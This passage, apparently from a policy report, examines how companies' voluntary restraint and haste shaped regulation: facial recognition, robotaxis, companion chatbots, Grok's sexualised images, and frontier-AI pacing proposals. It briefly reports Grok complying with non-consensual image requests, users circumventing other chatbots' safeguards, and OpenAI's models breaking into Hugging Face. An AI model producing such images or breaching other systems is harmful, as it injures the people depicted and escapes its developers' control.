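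Specialist suppliers kept selling facial recognition, including NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which had built its database by copying billions of photos from websites and social media. These companies had much more to lose by stopping than Amazon did because they depended far more on government customers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employed law enforcement officers and found in 2021 that 20 used facial recognition. In another GAO survey that year, 10 of 24 agencies planned to expand their use.

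The three companies' limits outlasted the prospect of a federal law. The House of Representatives passed the police reform bill in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate never did. In May 2021 Amazon extended its one-year ban indefinitely (ACLU of Washington, 2021). Microsoft went further in 2024 and barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's promise was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 the company signed a contract of about £55 million to build a biometric system for the British government that included facial recognition. IBM argued that the system was not the general-purpose kind it had given up.

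States and cities passed a patchwork of laws instead. Boston banned its police from using facial recognition in June 2020. Virginia nearly banned it in 2021, then relaxed the law a year later. By the end of 2024, about fifteen states limited police use in some way. The EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes. The protests and years of campaigning help explain both the American laws and the companies' decisions, so it is hard to tell whether the companies influenced legislators. Police could still buy the technology wherever the law allowed.

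### Cruise and Waymo

California regulated robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, before the events of 2023. A company needed one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a human driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. But the rules left companies a good deal of freedom to decide how fast to expand.

On August 10, 2023, the commission allowed both General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the motor vehicle department told the company to halve its fleet in the city. Cruise was also running cars in Phoenix, Austin and Houston and preparing to enter several more cities, and General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion of revenue from it in 2025. Waymo concentrated on Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.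 The two companies differed less inside San Francisco, where Waymo had about 250 cars, Cruise had up to 300, and both had asked for permission to expand.

On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

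Cruise employees met officials the next day and played a video of the crash, but didn't tell them that the car had dragged the woman. A law firm that Cruise hired reported that poor internet connections may have stopped some officials from seeing the dragging for themselves. The firm found no evidence that Cruise's leaders had meant to deceive anyone, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the safety of its cars and the company's misrepresentations. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report with the federal road safety agency, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

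The fine was small compared with the consequences that followed. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, recalled 950 of them and dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Waymo took much of the market that Cruise had hoped for. By September 2026 its service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or roughly 357,000 a week, as Hubbard (2026) calculated from state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo is also no longer expanding slowly. In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square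 miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But its cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so its lead doesn't prove that the business makes money.

Caution explains part of the difference between the two companies. Waymo tested in fewer places, so it had fewer kinds of street to master at once and fewer chances for a single crash to stop its service everywhere. But the October crash began with a human driver's mistake, and a careful company could have been just as unlucky. Cruise's account of the crash hurt the company at least as much as the crash itself. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it had contacted the federal safety agency the same day. The agency opened an investigation, and Waymo kept operating its service.

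Money also mattered. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded, and Alphabet could afford to wait. General Motors had to pay for robotaxis out of its profits from selling cars. When it gave up on them, it cited the time and money the service would need and the growing competition, by then mostly from Waymo. Cruise might have recovered with a more patient owner, since it had returned some cars to the road with human drivers by mid-2024.

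Because each operator needed its own permit, California could punish Cruise without stopping Waymo. Lawmakers later added some rules for all operators. Since July 2026, for example, California police have been able to issue a notice to a company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have also entered the market. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat to supervise.

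### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character in conversations that can go on for months. Character.AI runs one of the most popular services, where users create characters for each other to talk to. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, minors could chat for at most two hours a day, a limit that shrank over time. After the ban, they could still use the app to make videos and play structured stories. The company also began estimating users' ages to find children who had lied about theirs.

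Character.AI had already faced a year of lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the service's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Several other families sued, and in September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about child safety from seven companies, including Character.AI.

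On October 13, California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to make clear that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take measures to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

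Character.AI went well beyond SB 243, which lets minors keep chatting. Its decision was closer to two stricter proposals. One was a California bill, AB 1064, that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the company could show they weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms. The governor vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243. The other was the GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill to ban AI companions for minors nationwide, which senators introduced the day before Character.AI's announcement. A company can't make a decision like this overnight, so the GUARD Act probably didn't cause it. The lawsuits are a better explanation, because they exposed the company to damages for things it had already done, and every further month of chats with children added to the risk of more. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to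 settle with Garcia and several other families.

Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that under-18s made up less than 10% of about 20 million monthly users and that he expected some to leave. By that count, the company risked losing fewer than two million users. The true number may have been higher, because the count depended largely on the ages users gave. Teenagers are less likely than adults to pay for a subscription, so they probably accounted for a smaller share of revenue than of users. Outsiders can't easily measure how many left, because the company is private and some minors would have stayed by claiming to be adults.

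Teenagers who wanted to keep chatting could switch to other chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey taken shortly before the announcement, 9% of American teenagers said they used Character.AI and 59% said they used ChatGPT, which can also play a character. Many smaller companion apps were also available. If a teenager moved to an app with weaker protections, Character.AI's decision reduced the company's liability without making that teenager safer.

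Some large rivals did become more careful. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it built a new version, and OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users so it could apply stricter settings to minors. The Federal Trade Commission had questioned both companies, and OpenAI faced its own lawsuits over suicides, so they may have been responding to the same pressure as Character.AI rather than to its example. Brennen found that other states quickly copied laws like SB 243 in 2026, but SB 243 itself came before Character.AI's decision, so the decision can't have caused it.

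### Grok's images and the European ban

Some AI companies block requests to undress real people in photographs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was much more permissive with its chatbot Grok, which had an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to alter photos of women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Requests rose sharply on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The New York Times article conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition, included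 men and children, and estimated about three million.

The group also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children in under two weeks. The group extrapolated from 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Its definition of "sexualised" included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so some of the images may not have been illegal.

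xAI's permissiveness brought X attention. On January 6 the head of product at X said that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Two days later X limited image-making through Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it blocked requests for real people in revealing clothing. Neither limit applied to Grok's separate app and website.

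Other companies had better, though imperfect, safeguards. In January, Reuters reporters asked Grok to make sexualised pictures of colleagues and told it that the colleagues had not consented. It complied with 45 of the first 55 requests. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests. But Wired had reported in December that users were getting round Gemini's and ChatGPT's safeguards to put women in bikinis. OpenAI and Google had tried to stop this, while xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for its image tool. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) notes that Grok's safety team reportedly consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value".

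European law already required X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". When members of the European Parliament first proposed a specific ban, the European Commission replied that existing law was adequate to some degree, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. But Michael McNamara, who led part of the Parliament's work on the ban, saw a legal gap. EU law had dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026).

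McNamara had the stronger argument about tools that people use privately. Rules for platforms cover images that people share, but they may not cover an app that undresses a photo in private. Britain had the same problem. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, but said in February that the Online Safety Act only partly covered AI chatbots. Ofcom could examine what Grok posted on X but not what people made with the separate Grok app.

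The European Parliament announced in mid-January that it would seek a ban, prompted by Grok, according to Eunews (2026). It could pass one quickly because the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, was already before it. Lawmakers added the ban to that text, and governments adopted it on June 29, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records. The ban applied from December 2, less than a year after the images appeared. Supporters in some national governments called it the "Grok amendment". The evidence that one company's conduct led to a law is much stronger here than in the other cases.

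The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. Providers can't put such a system on the EU market unless it has "adequate technical safeguards" (European Parliament, *AI Act*), and businesses can't use one to make this material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

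Every provider of a general image generator in Europe must now have safeguards that a regulator would accept. OpenAI and Google had already built many of theirs, so they probably have little to add. A small company with an open image model may have much more to do. Even careful companies face a new risk, because users keep finding ways around filters and nobody yet knows how many failures a regulator will tolerate.

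xAI, meanwhile, had paid little for its haste by early December. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the service. Ofcom's investigation of X reached the stage of deciding whether the company had broken the law only in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), and the Commission had not finished its own. Vergnolle therefore doubts that Europe needed another law as much as it needed to enforce the ones it had. The new ban could suffer from the same weakness. A week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, as The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported.

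### What separates the cases

Restraint cost little for companies that earned most of their money elsewhere. Amazon could stop selling to the police because it hardly depended on those sales, and Character.AI gave up a group of users that made up a small part of its audience and a large part of its legal risk. Waymo's slow approach was expensive and required an owner willing to fund years of losses. A frontier developer that delays its main model is more like Waymo than Amazon.

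Rivals took the business when buyers had no reason to care which companies had refused to sell. Police forces wanted a working search tool, and Clearview sold them one. Customers who want a reliable product may behave differently. Robotaxi passengers, for example, had good reason to prefer the company that still had its permits.

Regulators' existing powers partly determined whether one company's haste led to rules for every company. California could suspend Cruise's permits, so most of the punishment fell on Cruise. European regulators had no similarly quick way to stop Grok, millions of people could see the harm, and a bill was already moving through Parliament. A careful company may therefore benefit from a licensing system that can single out a careless rival, although it would have to accept the same supervision.

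These patterns are guesses from four well-known cases, which were chosen for their interest and can't establish a general effect. Each market also changed for other reasons, including protests, lawsuits and the wealth of a parent company. A fair sample would have to include companies that held back and failed, or hurried and never had an accident, but these attract little attention.

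## Using voluntary limits to influence future law

When Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to the police in 2020, it hoped Congress would use the pause to write rules. Other companies limit themselves so that lawmakers will write weaker rules, or none. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the standard economic account of this pre-emptive self-regulation.

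### How much companies have to offer

In the economists' model, companies first choose how far to limit themselves, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a strict law. Campaigning takes money and effort because people have to organise, hire experts and win over legislators. Companies therefore only have to limit themselves enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile, which is less than the law would require.

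Suppose a strict law is worth 10 to the public and the campaign to win it would cost them 3. The public would gain 7 overall, so companies can prevent the campaign by offering voluntary limits worth 7 to the public. If the law would have cost the companies 12 and the limits cost them 6, they save 6.

If the campaign might fail, the offer must be worth the value of the law multiplied by the campaign's chance of success, minus the cost of campaigning.

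| Cost of campaigning | Chance of winning | Offer that prevents a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 7 |
| 1 | 100% | 9 |
| 8 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 30% | 0 |

After a serious accident, voters are already angry and campaigning for a law is easier, so companies have to offer stricter voluntary limits. They can offer less if the president is likely to veto the law, because the campaign is then less likely to succeed.

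In the first row, the public gets 7 either way, the companies save money and nobody spends 3 on politics. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, pointed out in "Green Firms Bearing Gifts", a 2003 article in the magazine *Regulation*, that the public can also still campaign later if the voluntary limits prove too weak.

Maxwell and his colleagues tested the theory on toxic emissions in US states. They used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to reduce their toxic releases. The proxy is indirect, though, and states with many conservationists may also have had more demanding customers or stricter local officials.

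The public does worse than in the example if companies deliver less than they promise and nobody can tell. An offer that appears to be worth 7 but delivers 3 leaves the public 4 worse off than a campaign would have. The calculation also leaves out people who can't campaign, such as those in other countries, whom an AI catastrophe could also harm. Even if the law would be worth another 20 to people abroad, companies need to offer only enough to satisfy voters at home.

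People may also settle for less than the model predicts. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) describes experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

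In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's accident hurt all of them. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt. The association wanted to improve safety, regain the public's trust and discourage further regulation.

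Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets. A company that used less paper in its offices could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company graded its own progress, no outsider had to check the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the Responsible Care program with other US chemical companies between 1990 and 1996. Members tended to pollute more than other companies in the same line of business. One analysis found that they also improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies.

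The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the study period. Someone who looked only at Responsible Care members could easily have credited the program with progress that other companies were also making.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own inspection body, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. That body had twice shared its assessments with the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge it. Responsible Care later moved in that direction. By 2002 it had a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

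AI safety frameworks have a similar weakness because companies write their own targets, though California can now fine a company that breaks its own framework. Outsiders also have less data. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies because US law makes factories report their toxic emissions. AI companies don't have to report comparable figures on risk, so if a voluntary programme achieved nothing, outsiders might not be able to prove it.

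### Asking for a law that binds rivals

A company that already pays for a precaution can gain from a law that requires it. Suppose a careful developer spends $50 million a year on tests and its rival spends nothing. A law requiring the tests would add $50 million a year to the rival's costs and nothing to the careful developer's. Such a law would burden small companies most, because $50 million is 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue but half for one with $100 million.

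Lyon's example is DuPont, the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. In 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont's CFC patents had expired long before and profit margins were low, but it had a large lead in developing substitutes. It therefore gained more from the ban than any other company.

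DuPont's willingness to give up CFCs voluntarily also suggested to regulators that other companies could probably do so at a reasonable cost. Politicians may find such a promise more convincing than lobbying because the company is putting its own business at risk. Lyon thought the environmental benefit of the ban probably outweighed any harm to competition, but warned that other laws of this kind might mainly protect the company that asked for them.

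Anthropic has already accepted outside evaluators and asks Congress to require them, which puts it in a position similar to DuPont's. Its acceptance shows legislators that a leading developer can work with such evaluators, and a law would impose the same burden on its rivals.

### What other companies and investors have sought

OpenAI, Google and Meta have more often asked for lighter or more uniform rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, but a year later all three companies opposed SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

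In 2025 OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. It also urged California's governor to treat a company as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with federal testers. This closely resembles pre-emptive self-regulation, because a company would accept a voluntary limit in exchange for avoiding a law. The state might still have gained, since the EU code requires substantial safety work.

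Much of the industry's main goal is now federal preemption, a national law that stops states from making their own rules on the same matter. Google asked for a federal law to prevent a patchwork of state rules on frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In an executive order that December, President Trump gave federal agencies until March 11, 2026, to complete several tasks aimed at preemption, but only the Justice Department met the deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The White House then asked Congress to override state laws broadly and leave AI regulation to existing agencies under a "light-touch" approach (Latham & Watkins, *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation*, 2026).

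The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation isn't proof of OpenAI's policy. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Meta set up separate committees to support state candidates friendly to AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

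There is a reasonable case for a single national law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, argues that a patchwork of state rules has proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies. But preemption also stops states from responding when Congress is slow. How much this reduces safety depends on what the federal law requires in return. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for only three years, and a safety group still complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

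### Anthropic's principles and its draft bill

Anthropic has publicly asked for stricter rules than its main rivals have. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models with aircraft and proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. Under the proposal, the government could block a model if it judged the risks unacceptable based on those tests, subject to safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

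On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft set a high bar for blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

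The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. He preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July.

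The FRONTIER Act also sets standards for outside evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models as the technology changed.

Both bills would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic had supported. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim found some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on models that escape containment.

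Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said Anthropic's draft bill put the company's June ideas into legislative language and left out some things it would eventually want (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Cimino's explanation shows why the draft left things out, but not why it made blocking a model so hard. The government's withdrawal order in June probably explains that better, since it gave Anthropic good reason to want a judge involved. But a court case is a poor way to stop a model that may cause a disaster within days.

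Amodei's November essay took a tougher position on most of these points:

| Issue | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with the government and certify themselves | Government agencies, or outsiders they license |
| What the government could block | Release or use, after winning in court | Release or training, through a defined administrative process |
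| State laws | Overrides state frontier laws | States may go further "in most areas" |

In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) described the power to stop training as close to requiring a licence to train. The November principles also keep ordinary liability, so a company that followed the law could still be sued if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz supports keeping liability and the limit on preemption, though he would let federal law override state law on everyday matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

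Judging by the principles, Anthropic either moved towards its critics' position within six weeks or had aims that the October draft left out. The principles are still an outline, so legislators will learn more about Dario Amodei's priorities from the next bill Anthropic sends them. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside his company.

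### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The AI industry's largest voluntary programme is now the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

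The Accord could prepare the way for Congress to write audits into law, as California did with safety frameworks. By the time Congress voted, auditors would have some experience and legislators would know roughly what audits cost.

Lyon's work suggests why the Accord could instead replace a law. He found that the US government tends to introduce voluntary programmes when political resistance rules out anything stronger. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, dropped it within months after fierce opposition, and then offered subsidies and voluntary programmes. Companies have more reason to fight a bill if they expect a mild programme to follow its defeat. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues also suggest that the Accord could replace a law. Voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when everyone joined, and the Accord covers most of the leading American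 developers.

A company that misses the December deadline may not break any law, but it might still fear the administration, which had already used export controls against Anthropic. That threat gives the Accord some of the force that Responsible Care lacked, but it depends on one president's priorities, and the public can't invoke it.

For now, the Accord probably makes an audit law easier to write but less urgent. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but any bill must still survive a veto. The Accord will have replaced legislation if the administration cites it as a reason to reject an audit bill, or if the companies oppose a bill that requires what they have already promised.

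### Regulatory capture and who created the race

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators serve the industry they are meant to control. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of frightening people into supporting rules that would hurt start-ups. A leaked draft of Trump's order on state laws similarly blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, spares smaller companies. That answers the charge about start-ups well, but the law could still favour Anthropic over a large rival that had done less safety work.

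Dave Karpf objects to companies setting the pace because he thinks they will shape the rules to suit themselves. He believes Amodei is genuinely concerned but puts his commercial ambitions first and supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage. When Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, Karpf responded that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators paid far less than the staff beside them may hope for a job at the company, while those paid the same may depend on the people they are checking.

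Karpf wrote in September, before Amodei proposed leaving liability intact and letting an agency stop a training run. Those proposals answer part of Karpf's complaint, but his doubts about embedded evaluators will remain until a law gives the evaluators power that the company can't withdraw. Sacks thought Anthropic was asking for too much regulation, while Karpf wants the government to write stricter rules without letting the industry shape them.

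Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the AI race. He told Axios that they had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

The companies' opposition to SB 1047 and their support for preemption fit Tegmark's account. They would have competed for valuable prizes anyway, but a common rule could have reduced what each lost by being careful. Amodei defends the delay by arguing that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers while creating pointless paperwork. His argument is persuasive for detailed technical standards, but less so for a simple duty to test models and report the results, because many companies had already promised to do that in 2023.

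### Evidence of sincere support

A company's support for rules it already follows is little evidence of its motives, because a sincere company and a calculating one would both support them. Support for a rule that would hurt the company more than its rivals is better evidence of sincerity. For example, the developer with the most capable model could back a limit that would bind it first. It could also accept an agency with the power to raise standards later, since it can't be sure those standards will suit it.

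Outsiders could also compare a company's public position with the amendments it requests and the candidates it funds. Anthropic's record is mixed by this test, since it has paid for campaigns in favour of AI safeguards but circulated a bill weaker than its own public proposal. The texts of OpenAI's proposed amendments would help settle its dispute with Bores over state audit bills.

It will be much harder to argue that Anthropic's motive is to protect its lead if it still wants the government to be able to stop training after a rival overtakes it.

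## Slowing down together with rivals

Suppose the company with five weeks of cyber tests left and the rival that plans to release in two weeks agreed not to release any model before finishing such tests. Each would then lose much less by waiting. But they would have to agree on which models need the tests and what result ends the wait. Each would also need a way to check on the other and a response if the other cheated. Their lawyers would have to be satisfied that the law allows competitors to agree to hold back products.

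By early December 2026, no frontier developers had announced an agreement to slow down together. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) attributes this to each laboratory's doubt that the others would follow.

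### What employees asked for in July

On July 28, 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development.

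The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). In a copy of the list posted on GitHub on the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous. Most employees didn't sign, so the statement is weak evidence of what the whole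 workforce thinks, but several signers direct the research that a slowdown would hold back.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI added that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. This did not commit the company to doing anything in July.

Nate Soares complained that the wording was too soft. The statement's "emerging risks" could mean models that break into other companies or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz defended the ambiguity because it let people with different fears sign the same request, even if they disagreed about when to use the tools once somebody had built them.

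### What the company heads endorsed in September

On September 12, Amodei published his plan for pacing frontier AI development. The heads of three rival laboratories responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

| Person | What he said | What he committed his company to that day |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed a three-step plan | Accepting embedded evaluators |
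| Elon Musk, SpaceX (which includes the former xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Accepting embedded evaluators: "we will do the same", as Reece quotes a separate reply |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details "need working through" | Nothing specific |

None of them agreed to a speed or a date. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation.

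David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Each company could slow down on its own, as Anthropic later did by delaying its next model, but antitrust law made it risky for them to agree to slow down together.

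### Amodei's three steps and two speed limits

Amodei's three steps don't have to happen in order. In the first, every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify compliance.

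In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation, two of which would limit the speed of development. One would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a stronger new model to help build its successors, in order to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The other is pacing the frontier itself, which he had defined in September as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

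The proposed wait is several times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted on its own. By the same arithmetic as for the shorter wait, a company would lose 6 to 9 days' work if the new model made researchers 10% faster, and 60 to 90 days' work if it doubled their speed. Under a 90-day wait, a company that finished a stronger model every 45 days would always be doing its research with a model two versions old. The wait would delay the use of each model to help build the next, but progress would continue because staff could still improve models by other means.

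### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI's proposal limits how capable a model may become, whereas Amodei's wait delays when a company may use it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed on November 22 that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

In pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If that probability is always one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is therefore better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they call the loss.

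GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability that a model gave the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. As loss fell, OpenAI's models progressed from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems.

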